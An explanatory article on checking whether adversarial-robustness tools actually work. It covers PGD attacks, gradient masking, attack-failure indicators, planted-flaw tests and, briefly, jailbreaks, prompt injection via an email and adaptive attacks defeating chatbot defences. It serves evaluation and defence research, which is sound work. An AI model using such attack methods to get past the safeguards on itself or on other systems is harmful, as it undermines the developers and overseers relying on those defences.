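# How to Validate the Tools That Measure AI Robustness

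## What robustness tools measure and why they need their own tests

A robustness evaluation tool measures how well an AI system withstands attempts to make it fail. Some tools attack the system by searching for inputs that produce a wrong or forbidden output, while others try to prove that no such input exists. Developers use the scores to compare defences, and the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking's weaknesses and concluded that safety benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they evaluate. A good score may mean that the system is robust, but a tool that is too weak, misjudges outputs or runs in the wrong setup can produce the same score.

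### Attacking an image classifier

Suppose a car maker wants to test a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs. The classifier is the *target*. An *attack* is a procedure that searches for inputs on which the target fails. Here, the attack slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign until the classifier outputs "speed limit". If the change stays within the test's limits, the altered photograph is an *adversarial example*.

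*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one, and D(x, x′) the distance between them. Then x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the test allows. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't alter the correct label, so a person would still recognize a picture of a stop sign as a stop sign.

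The budget is part of the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The attacker may want to cause any mistake, or only a specific one, such as making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a white-box test the attacker has full access to the model's internals, while in a black-box test the attacker can only send it pictures and see its answers. A robustness claim without a threat model is hard to test fairly, because an attacker with no limits could just replace the picture.

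*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the target still classifies correctly under attack. If the target classifies 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly without an attack, and the attack then finds adversarial examples for 350 of those, measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a better attack would have broken another 200, the true figure is at most 40%. As long as the attack's successes are genuine, any error makes the measured figure too high, because a picture counts as correct when the attack misses its adversarial examples.

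Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put forward projected gradient descent (PGD) as the strongest attack of this kind. PGD takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls the picture back inside the budget if the step left it, and repeats, often from several random starting points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that an older method, which takes the whole step at once, underestimates how vulnerable a network can be.

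Even a good attack can fail against a new defence when the model is still vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, on existing defences. Some defences, for instance, distort the gradient so that PGD misses adversarial examples that still exist. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test.

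A *verifier* works through the network's arithmetic to try to prove that no picture within the budget changes the answer, rather than searching for one that does. It is useful only if it is *sound*, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true.

### Attacking a chatbot

The second target is a chatbot whose developer trained it to refuse certain requests, such as help with writing malware. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two relevant kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the restrictions on the model's output. A prompt injection exploits the mixing of untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as when the chatbot summarises an email that contains instructions for the chatbot.

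Text has no obvious ε, because a rewritten request may share no words with the original and still mean the same thing. Threat models for text therefore limit the attacker in other ways. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker by knowledge, constraints and computing effort. For a chatbot, this means specifying, for example, how many attempts the attacker gets and which part of the text the attacker may write.

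Scoring is harder too. A classifier's answer either matches the label or does not, but a *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, has to decide whether a chatbot's reply really contains the forbidden help. The headline number is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. If an attacker gets ten tries at each of 200 forbidden requests, and the judge marks at least one success for 30 of them, the ten-try ASR is 15%. With one try at each, it would probably be lower.

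A chatbot becomes an agent when it has access to email and files, and the accounts, documents and services around it form its *test environment*. The agent's words are then poor evidence of what it has done. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's claim to have disclosed a secret does not establish a leak, because a leak occurs only if the secret reaches someone without permission to see it. Their benchmark, *GreyZone*, is built on real agent applications and checks for leaks with an *oracle*, a program that examines recorded actions and the state of the system.

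### When an attack finds nothing

If the attack on the road-sign classifier fails on every picture, the score is the same whether the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes both explanations.

A flawed evaluation can account for nearly all of a defence's reported robustness. Sarkar and colleagues had published a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but Zimmermann and colleagues found a flaw in the evaluation code. Certain layers of the network, which rescale signals using statistics of the data, were still adjusting during the attack, so the model's behaviour shifted while PGD was attacking it. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy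 fell to 1% or less.

Chatbot defences have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. According to NIST's taxonomy, new mitigations often look very powerful until somebody tries a kind of attack the designers did not foresee.

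Average performance can be estimated closely by taking the mean over a few hundred random inputs. Robustness concerns the worst case, meaning the maximum error over every allowed change to each input, and Carlini and colleagues explain that this maximum is usually intractable to compute exactly. Random testing is a bad substitute. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Attacks find failures much more effectively than random testing, but Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst example.

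A successful attack therefore produces an example that others can check. Anyone can measure the altered stop sign's distance from the original and run the classifier on it. A chatbot transcript takes more judgment to assess, but people can still read it; Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand to make sure that the attacks were not exploiting flaws in the scoring. A failed attack shows only that the methods tried did not work. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it is the claim that *no* attack succeeds, which no finite list of failed attacks can establish.

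When a verifier reports that a model is robust, the claim covers every allowed input. Checking examples therefore can't confirm it, but a single genuine adversarial example refutes it. If the verifier stops without reaching an answer, it has shown nothing about the model's robustness.

### Which way the errors point

Besides a weak search, a bug in the code that calls the attack can also produce a wrong score. Zimmermann and colleagues describe another published evaluation whose code passed the wrong labels to a working attack. The attack pushed pictures away from the classifier's own prediction instead of from the correct label, so it corrected the classifier's mistake on some pictures that were already misclassified.

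Tests of agents can go wrong in different ways. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system that generates attack cases for agents, checks the starting state, because a case whose success condition already holds before the agent runs will count as a break whatever the agent does. It also rejects cases that plant text where the agent would never look during its task. Zhou and colleagues add that a timeout or a failed delivery does not show that the agent resisted the attack.

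| Part of the tool | Typical error | How the target looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | It stops too early, or the defence distorts its gradient | Safer than it is |
| Code around the attack | It supplies wrong labels, or lets the model shift during the run | Safer |
| Budget check | It accepts changes larger than ε | Weaker |
| Verifier | It declares something proved that is false | Safer |
| Verifier | It gives up, and the report counts this as a failure of the target | Weaker |
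| Judge | It misses real successes | Safer |
| Judge | It marks harmless replies as successes | Weaker |
| Statistics | The sample is too small, or the report leaves out the number of attempts | Either |
| Environment, delivery | The attack never reaches the agent, and the report counts this as resistance | Safer |
| Environment, starting state | The success condition holds before the agent acts | Weaker |

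Errors in opposite directions can cancel. A weak attack paired with a judge that counts too many successes may give a chatbot an ASR of 15% that is about right, but the errors would no longer cancel on the next model. Errors that make a target look safer are probably more dangerous, because someone may deploy the system and because the errors are harder to catch. Developers recheck their code when a score is suspiciously bad, but usually not when it is good. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe in it when the standard attacks fail.

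### Testing the tool instead of the model

In an ordinary model evaluation, the evaluator assumes the tool works and uses it to test the model. In *tool validation*, the evaluator tests the tool itself by running it on cases whose right answer is already known or by comparing its results with independent evidence. Any disagreement counts against the tool.

Earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo mainly grade agents under attack. GreyZone, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, instead grades automated red-teaming services, which are programs that generate attacks and deliver them through an application's own interfaces. It has 46 scenarios across 10 applications, and in each one an oracle determines what happened without relying on the service's own report. Even with independent scoring, if every service fails on a scenario, it is unclear whether the services are too weak or the violation is impossible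 there, unless somebody has shown that it is possible. AutoRedClaw accepts an attack case as achievable once an attack on it has succeeded.

The most direct source of known answers is the *planted flaw*, a weakness that the tester adds on purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues plant flaws in image classifiers with their binarization test, which eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. The method also works on checking software. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes mechanical checks on the output of untrusted solvers and a trial of those checks against planted defects. From the start, the checks rejected all 5 spurious proofs and all 39 defects in a translation step. They missed 14 of 17 defects in four other classes, which included empty tests and ways of bypassing verification. Had these defects not been planted, all 14 would have looked like correct passes. After repairs, the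 checks rejected all 17.

Passing a test does not validate a tool for every use. Zimmermann and colleagues stress that an attack's strength depends on the defence it faces. It also depends on the threat model. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box ones. Someone who validated an attack for the black-box setting and then quoted its score as the network's general robustness would overstate it by at least 18 points. Anyone reporting a validation result therefore has to name the tool, the type of target and the threat model.

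### How much a failed attack is worth

Four terms describe how good a tool is. The first, *validity*, is whether the score measures what people take it to mean. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. They object that these proportions measure resistance to specific prompts but are described in language that suggests general safety. The second, *reliability*, is whether the tool gives the same score when run again. An attack that always fails because of a bug is reliable but not valid, though people easily mistake reliability for validity.

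*Sensitivity* is the share of vulnerable targets on which the tool finds a failure, and *specificity* is the share of robust targets on which it correctly reports none. Judges have similar error rates, but for single replies. To estimate sensitivity, you need targets known to be vulnerable. For example, an attack that breaks 12 of 40 classifiers with planted flaws has an estimated sensitivity of 0.30. To estimate specificity, you need targets known to be robust, which are much scarcer because showing that a target is robust requires a proof.

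The more sensitive an attack is, the stronger the evidence of robustness when it fails. Imagine 1,000 targets, half of them vulnerable, and assume for now that the tool never reports a false success. An attack with a sensitivity of 0.30 breaks 150 of the 500 vulnerable targets and misses 350. The 500 robust targets also survive, so the chance that a surviving target is vulnerable is 350/850, or 41%, which is not much lower than the 50% before the test. An attack with a sensitivity of 0.95 misses only 25 vulnerable targets, which lowers the chance to 25/525, or about 5%.

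In symbols, with prior probability p, sensitivity s and specificity c, Bayes' theorem gives

P(vulnerable | attack failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c].

The result also depends on the prior probability that a target is vulnerable, and 50% may be too low given how many published defences have been broken. With a prior of 90%, a target that survives the weak attack still has an 86% chance of being vulnerable, and one that survives the strong attack has a 31% chance. The tool can also report false breaks. If it does so on one robust target in ten, the weak attack in the 50% example produces 150 real breaks and 50 false ones, so a quarter of the reported breaks are wrong.

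In this arithmetic, "vulnerable" has to mean vulnerable within the threat model. NIST's taxonomy cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, prompts exist that will trigger it. Without the limits of a threat model, almost every chatbot would therefore count as vulnerable before the test begins. Five runs of the weak attack also shouldn't be counted as five different attacks. If a distorted gradient stopped it once, it will very likely stop it again, so the repeats add almost no information.

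### What tests the test?

An obvious objection is that if a tool needs a test before anyone can trust it, the test needs one too, and so on without end. The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar circle in the early search for gravitational waves and called it the experimenters' regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were arriving, but they would recognise a good detector by whether it gave the right result, and nobody knew what that was. The same problem arises when an untested attack is used on a classifier of unknown robustness.

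The first reply is calibration, which means checking that an apparatus reproduces a known result before using it on an unknown one. *Experiment in Physics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists this first among its strategies for validating an observation. For robustness tools, calibration stops the regress early because checking a known answer is much easier than finding an unknown one. Suppose a tester plants an adversarial example in a classifier. If a tool then reports that the classifier is robust, the tool is wrong. The tester can confirm that the example is there with one distance calculation and one run of the model, without a search or an attack of uncertain strength.

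It is still unclear whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Physicists have the same worry about the artificial signals they feed into a detector. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Allan Franklin answered Collins by arguing that the gravitational-wave dispute was not typical of physics. His answer depends on whether the artificial signal is an adequate substitute for the real one. This can be hard to judge for planted flaws in a new defence. If an attack finds 95% of planted flaws but only 60% of natural ones, the chance of vulnerability in the example above is 29%, not 5%.

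## Reading an attack's run for signs that it failed

At each step of an attack's search, the evaluator can log the current image, the gradient the attack is following and the *loss*, a number that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer the attacker wants. Some patterns in this log show that the search did not work properly.

### Defences that break the search

Some defences distort the gradient that PGD follows, making it zero, undefined or too noisy to guide the attack. Researchers call this *obfuscated gradients*, or gradient masking.

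Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, trains a classifier to be extremely confident. Its last layer, the softmax, then converts raw scores into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer calculates a gradient of zero. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports a robust accuracy of 95% for a distilled classifier of handwritten digits attacked with PGD. When the attack on the same classifier used the raw scores instead of the probabilities, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

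Many other defences have looked robust for similar reasons. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner analysed the defences at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and concluded that obfuscated gradients gave a false sense of security. Carlini and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident, because a layer that rounds its values or saturates can destroy the gradient. Their 2019 guidelines list checks for such cases, but Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that the robustness of 13 defences published after the guidelines was still overstated. Pintor and colleagues think researchers neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply, and set out to automate part of the work.

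### Comparing attacks that have a known order

We can deduce how the results of some pairs of attacks should compare, even if nobody knows how robust the classifier is. Several of the checks in the 2019 guidelines use these comparisons.

Every picture within a budget of 4 is also within a budget of 8, so at least as many pictures can be broken at 8 as at 4. If PGD breaks 40% of the pictures at a budget of 4 but only 35% at a budget of 8, the run at 8 must have missed adversarial examples that the run at 4 found, and 35% underestimates how many pictures can be broken at that budget.

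An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes one large step, because it can recompute the gradient along the way. If the many-step attack does worse, the code or the step size is probably wrong. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for one image. The curve should mostly fall, and if it doesn't, a smaller step may help.

With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every picture, since it could replace a stop sign with a photograph of a speed limit sign. An attack that still fails isn't searching properly. A budget of half the brightness scale per pixel is already enough to make robustness impossible, because every pixel value is within that distance of mid-grey. The attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, and the classifier can do no better than guess.

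A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and has the gradient as well. If a black-box attack, or even random noise, fools the model on pictures where PGD failed, the defence is probably masking its gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison picture by picture, because an attack can do better on average and still miss examples that a weaker one finds. The robustness leaderboard RobustBench automates a version of this check by flagging an evaluation when a black-box attack leaves a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based ones. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the gradient-based attacks worked, because black-box attacks can also fail, especially against defences that make random choices. For those defences, the guidelines suggest fixing the random choice and attacking again. If the attack still fails, randomness wasn't what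 stopped it, and the attack probably needs repair.

If an attack has already converged, doubling the number of steps should not change the result. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so there is little reason to stop a test early. For small photographs and a budget of 8, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one published case needed a million. Long runs take a lot of computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) presents a method that detects when PGD has started to cycle through the same pictures and stops the run there, which gives exactly the same robustness estimate as letting it continue.

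Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as a pass-or-fail test. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item. Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the strongest defences of the time, failed at least one.

### Six ways a gradient attack fails

Pintor and colleagues start from a general description of gradient-based attacks, so that they can tie each failure to a particular step. The attack looks for a change δ to the picture x that solves

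minimise L(x + δ, y_t; θ), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here L is the loss, y_t the wrong label the attacker wants, θ the model's parameters and d the number of pixel values. The first condition keeps the change within the budget, and the other keeps every pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting point, such as the original picture or a randomly altered copy.
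2. If part of the target has no usable gradient, choose a *surrogate*, a similar model that does have one.
3. Repeat n times: compute the gradient, move δ a step of size α in the direction that lowers the loss, and pull the result back inside the limits.
4. Return the best δ from the whole path.

For each of six failures, Pintor and colleagues give an indicator that detects it and a remedy.

*Unavailable gradients* (I1) fires when the gradient is exactly zero or its calculation produces an error. Distillation and any component without a derivative, such as JPEG compression, cause this. The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the component as normal to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if the component left the picture unchanged. This is a good approximation when the component's output looks much like its input, as with a filter that removes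 noise.

*Unstable predictions* (I2) covers gradients that exist but are useless because the loss jumps around between almost identical pictures. The indicator draws s random pictures within a small distance r of x and compares their losses L₁, …, Lₛ with the loss L₀ at x itself:

V(x) = min( (1/s) Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1 ).

Pintor and colleagues use s = 100 and r = 10⁻³, and the indicator fires if V(x) is at least τ = 10%. For example, if the loss at x is 2.0 and nearby losses differ from it by 0.3 on average, V is 15% and the indicator fires. In the appendix, they report average values of 41% and 100% for two defences with noisy gradients, and less than 4% for the seven other models. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the loss over many random versions of the picture, or over the defence's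 random choices, so that the jumps largely cancel.

*Silent success* (I3) fires when the attack found an adversarial example during its run but returned a picture that the target classifies correctly. It points to a programming error in step 4, which can be fixed by returning the best picture found instead of the last one.

*Incomplete optimization* (I4) fires when the loss was still falling at the end of the run. Because the raw loss can bounce up and down, the indicator uses L̂, the lowest loss so far at each step. It then calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last k steps:

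D(x) = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾| / (maxᵢ L̂⁽ⁱ⁾ − minᵢ L̂⁽ⁱ⁾).

The setting is k = 10, and the indicator fires if D(x) is at least μ = 1%. Take an invented run of 20 steps whose loss never dips lower between the steps shown:

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Lowest loss so far | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The last ten steps lowered the best loss from 2.0 to 1.5, out of a total improvement of 3.5. D is therefore 0.5/3.5, or 14%, and the attack needs more steps or a larger step size. If the evaluator extends the run to 100 steps, and the lowest loss is 1.01 at step 90 and 1.00 at step 100, D falls to 0.01/4.00, or 0.25%, and the indicator no longer flags the run. I4 also fails to flag a run whose loss never moved, because that loss curve is flat at the end too. Distillation scored 0 on I4, and its problem showed up only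 on other indicators.

*Transfer failure* (I5) fires when a picture fools the surrogate but not the real target. One team that defended a classifier with JPEG compression attacked the classifier without the compression, then tried the resulting pictures on the defended version. The remedy is to adapt the attack so that its loss or surrogate includes every part of the defence, which still takes human work. Of these indicators, I5 comes closest to measuring whether an attack is adaptive, but it can't detect a badly adapted attack that runs directly on the complete target, because that attack uses no surrogate.

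*Unconstrained attack failure* (I6) uses the unlimited-budget check as an indicator. The evaluator removes the limit ε, which guarantees that adversarial examples exist, and attacks again. If the attack still finds none, it has got stuck, perhaps where the loss is flat. The evaluator then has to design a different loss that avoids this problem, and Pintor and colleagues know of no easy way to automate that.

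The order of the checks saves computing time. The evaluator computes I1 and I2 on a few pictures before the attack, because an unusable gradient would make the full run pointless. The evaluator checks I3, I4 and I5 after the run. If any of them raises an alarm, the evaluator fixes the attack and repeats it on the affected pictures. If none does and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries I6 on a few pictures. For I1, I2 and I6, an alarm on a single picture is enough to report the failure. Pintor and colleagues set cautious thresholds because they consider missing a flawed evaluation much worse than questioning a sound one.

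### A bug in four attack libraries

Pintor and colleagues identified silent success by matching failures to the steps of the general algorithm. Many attack programs skip the comparison in step 4 and return whatever picture they end on. If the search crosses into the wrong class at iteration 30 and returns to the correct class by iteration 50, the program reports a failure and discards the adversarial example.

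Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Together they had about 12,000 stars on GitHub, a rough indication of how many people the bug may have affected. AutoAttack, a popular suite of attacks, has a related flaw. It returns the original picture when no attack succeeds, which spoils tests that then try the picture on another model.

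How much the bug matters depends on the defence. When the loss falls smoothly, the last picture is usually the best one or close to it. K-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, has a very noisy loss. Against it, PGD found and discarded an adversarial example for 23 of 100 pictures. Counting those 23 would have lowered the measured robust accuracy from 67% to 44% without improving the search.

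At least one of the libraries, Torchattacks, kept the bug for years. In July 2026 the documentation for its latest version still showed PGD code that takes a fixed number of steps, ten by default, and returns the final picture. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for Pintor's research group's attack library, SecML-Torch, attacks k-winners-take-all on five pictures. Foolbox's PGD breaks none of them; SecML-Torch's own PGD, which keeps the best picture, breaks two; and a version that also averages over random neighbours breaks four. Five pictures are far too few to estimate robust accuracy, and the two PGD programs may differ in other ways, but this is the ranking one would expect from the bug.

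Pintor and colleagues recommend wrapping the attack in a function that checks every picture on its path and keeps the best one. This works even if the library hasn't fixed its own code.

### Results on published defences

To test the indicators, Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attacks on seven published defences, applied the remedies for the indicators that were triggered, and attacked again, using 100 pictures in each run. They also tried AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, with two standard losses. Cross-entropy uses the classifier's probabilities, while the difference of logits ratio (DLR) uses its raw scores.

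| Defence | Alarms in the original attack | Original robust accuracy | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | After fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | I1, I6 | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | I2, I3, I4, I6 | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | I2, I3, I4 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | I4, I6 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
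| Detector that examines nearby decisions | I4, I5, I6 | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | I5 | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | I4, I6 | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

No defence kept more than 9% robust accuracy after the fixes, and some of the fixes were simple. The ensemble's designers had used only ten steps of PGD, and with 100 steps its robust accuracy dropped from 48% to 0%. The original attack on the detector had moved each pixel in proportion to the gradient, which was so small that the picture hardly changed. PGD normally uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step. Using the sign and increasing the steps from 50 to 100 cut the detector's robust accuracy from 77% to 1%. Some alarms still went off for k-winners-take-all after the fixes, which suggests that its 9% is still too high.

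AutoPGD's results show why an automatic attack needs the same scrutiny. Switching from one loss to the other moves the score for distillation from 99% to 0%, and the score for the detector from 3% to 68%. Running both and keeping the lower score is better, but it would still leave k-winners-take-all at 28%, the random transformations at 12% and JPEG compression at 51%, all far above the scores from the repaired attacks. In all three cases, at least one indicator fired.

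This is good evidence that the indicators can find known faults, but weaker evidence that they can find new ones. Pintor and colleagues picked six of the seven defences because earlier work had shown that their evaluations were wrong, and they set the I2 and I4 thresholds using the same models. The seventh, deep neural rejection, is more informative because nobody had broken it before. It adds a "reject" answer for suspicious pictures. The indicators showed that the attack hadn't converged and sometimes got trapped in the "reject" answer, and an attack that avoids the trap lowered robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

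The false alarm rate is harder to judge because only two image classifiers with sound evaluations were tested. No indicator fired for either the undefended classifier, which had 0% robust accuracy, or the one trained on adversarial examples, which had 48%.

Pintor and colleagues then ran AutoPGD on six more recent models, five of them from RobustBench. Measured robust accuracy was between 47% and 65% for five of the models and 90% for the sixth. I6 fired for all six. For most of them it fired on two to five of the ten pictures tested, and for the model with 90% it fired on all ten. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, but they did not repair these attacks, so there are no corrected scores. I6 shows that the search got stuck even with no limit on the perturbation, but that doesn't mean adversarial examples exist within the budget of 8/255. The true robust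 accuracy could be much lower than the measured one, or about the same.

### Other kinds of input

The indicators apply to any attack that follows a gradient, though some need adjusting. Pintor and colleagues tested them on MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program to decide whether it is malware. Byte values are only codes. Byte 65 is no more similar to byte 66 than to byte 200, so a small distance from x has no direct meaning. To compute I2, they therefore sampled in the network's embedding space, which represents each byte as a point, and converted the samples back into bytes. Three indicators fired, including silent success on 12% of the programs, so MalConv's measured robust accuracy of 26% is probably too high. None fired for a speech classifier, which the attack broke completely, or for a simple Android malware detector.

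Text consists of discrete symbols too, so a gradient-based attack on a chatbot would need a similar adjustment. When a person or another model rewrites the prompts instead, there is no gradient to inspect, so I1 and I2 don't apply, but the comparisons between attacks still do. For example, if an attacker's ten tries include the one try from an earlier test, the ten-try ASR can't be lower than the one-try ASR. Carlini and colleagues also advise attacking a similar model without the defence. For a chatbot with an input filter, that means rerunning the same attack with the filter off. If the attack still fails, a near-zero ASR with the filter on is no evidence that the filter works.

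### A run without alarms

Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which catch known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. Nobody had previously described two of their six failures, silent success and getting stuck even without a budget, and a new defence could stop an attack in a seventh way. In their own results, AutoPGD with cross-entropy triggered none of the indicators on the detector but was still slightly wrong, leaving it with 3% robust accuracy when the repaired attack left it with 1%.

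An alarm is therefore more informative than its absence. It identifies a fault that the evaluator can fix, and rerunning the attack after the fix shows how much the fault mattered. A run without alarms rules out some explanations for the attack's failure, but gives no estimate of the attack's sensitivity.

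## Planting adversarial examples to test an attack

To find out how many adversarial examples an attack misses, a tester needs pictures for which an adversarial example is known to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues produce them with the *binarization test*, which turns the defence being evaluated into a slightly different classifier with a known weakness and then runs the original attack on it. The test also works for black-box attacks and for attacks prepared on another model because, unlike the indicators in the previous section, it does not require examining the attack's internal workings.

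### Building a classifier with a known weakness

Most image classifiers have two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is every layer except the last, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, the *readout*, computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest sum. Zimmermann and colleagues replace only the readout, to keep the classifier as close as possible to the original defence.

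The new readout has just two classes. It no longer tells frogs from lorries, but tells whether someone has changed one particular picture by less than the full budget or by exactly the full budget. For each test picture x_c, the tester goes through these steps:

1. Draw N_i random pictures from inside the *ε-ball*, the set of all pictures within a distance ε of x_c. These inner points stay slightly clear of the edge.
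2. Draw N_b random pictures at a distance of exactly ε. These are the boundary points.
3. Run all of them, and x_c itself, through the feature extractor f*. Label the features of x_c and the inner points 0, and those of the boundary points 1.
4. Train a linear readout g to separate the two groups. If g can't get every point right, skip this picture.
5. Join the two parts into a new classifier, h(x) = g(f*(x)), and run the original attack on h, starting from x_c.

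Because g separates the groups perfectly, h labels x_c 0 and every boundary point 1. Each boundary point is within the budget, so it is an adversarial example for x_c, and the tester knows where it is. The attack succeeds if it finds any picture within the budget that h labels 1, even if that picture isn't one of the boundary points. The share of test pictures on which the attack succeeds is its *test score*, which estimates the attack's per-picture sensitivity to this kind of flaw.

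For most defences, Zimmermann and colleagues used 999 inner points and one boundary point per picture. They placed the boundary point at a corner of the ε-ball, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full budget. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the ball has about 2³⁰⁷² corners, and an attack that guesses corners at random will practically never hit the planted one. The attack can still succeed by landing in the region around the planted corner that h also labels 1.

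The new readout could remove an obstacle that stopped the attack on the real defence. Some weak attacks fail because the classifier's raw scores are very large or very small, as happened to PGD with defensive distillation. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescale the weights of the new readout, g, until its scores cover the same range as the original classifier's.

### Setting the difficulty

A test that random guessing can pass would not show how well an attack works. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also attack each h with 400 random pictures, 200 from inside the ε-ball and 200 from its corners, and record whether h labels at least one of them 1. The share of test pictures for which this happens is the *random attack success rate* (R-ASR).

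The tester can make the test easier by adding boundary points, or harder by adding inner points, because g then has to label more of the ball 0. The readout's threshold also affects the difficulty. Suppose g reduces the features to one number, which is 3 for the planted example and 2 for the inner point closest to it. Any threshold between 2 and 3 separates the groups perfectly. With a threshold of 2.1, many pictures around the planted example also count as adversarial, but hardly any do with 2.999, which is equivalent to the threshold Zimmermann and colleagues used.

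They show the effect on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, using three attacks of known strength. The PGD attack from the original evaluation left a robust accuracy of 32.32%, AutoPGD left 8.16%, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, left 0.71%. As the threshold moved towards the planted example, the success rates of random guessing, PGD and AutoPGD all fell. FAB still found an adversarial example for every picture, so the harder test correctly separated it from the two weaker attacks.

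The test can also be too hard. If the planted examples are harder to find than any in the real defence, even an attack that would break the defence will fail the test. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack succeeds on almost every picture. They set the pass mark at a test score of 0.95, and an attack that doesn't reach it at any setting fails. If the attack reaches it, the tester compares the score with the R-ASR at the same setting.

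The R-ASR is essential in this procedure because the tester has adjusted the difficulty to suit the attack, and almost any attack will pass if the test is easy enough. A score of 0.96 is good evidence that the attack can search if the R-ASR is 0.05, but very weak evidence if the R-ASR is 0.90. Zimmermann and colleagues ask for a score "substantially higher" than the R-ASR but give no threshold, so anyone who reports a pass should report both figures.

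### Defences that reject suspicious pictures

Some defences add a detector, which rejects pictures that look manipulated. An attack then has to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time, so the binarization test has to check that the attack can do both.

In the *regular test*, the tester redraws the boundary points until the detector accepts them. This guarantees that there is an adversarial example the detector accepts. Some attacks on detectors also need a sample picture from the other class to imitate, so the tester supplies pictures that lie outside the ε-ball, that the detector accepts, and that h labels 1.

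An attack can pass the regular test without accounting for the detector. The detector was designed for ordinary pictures and classes, so it may reject very little in the new two-class problem. If it rejects only 3% of the altered pictures, an attack that fools h every time would still score 0.97 and pass.

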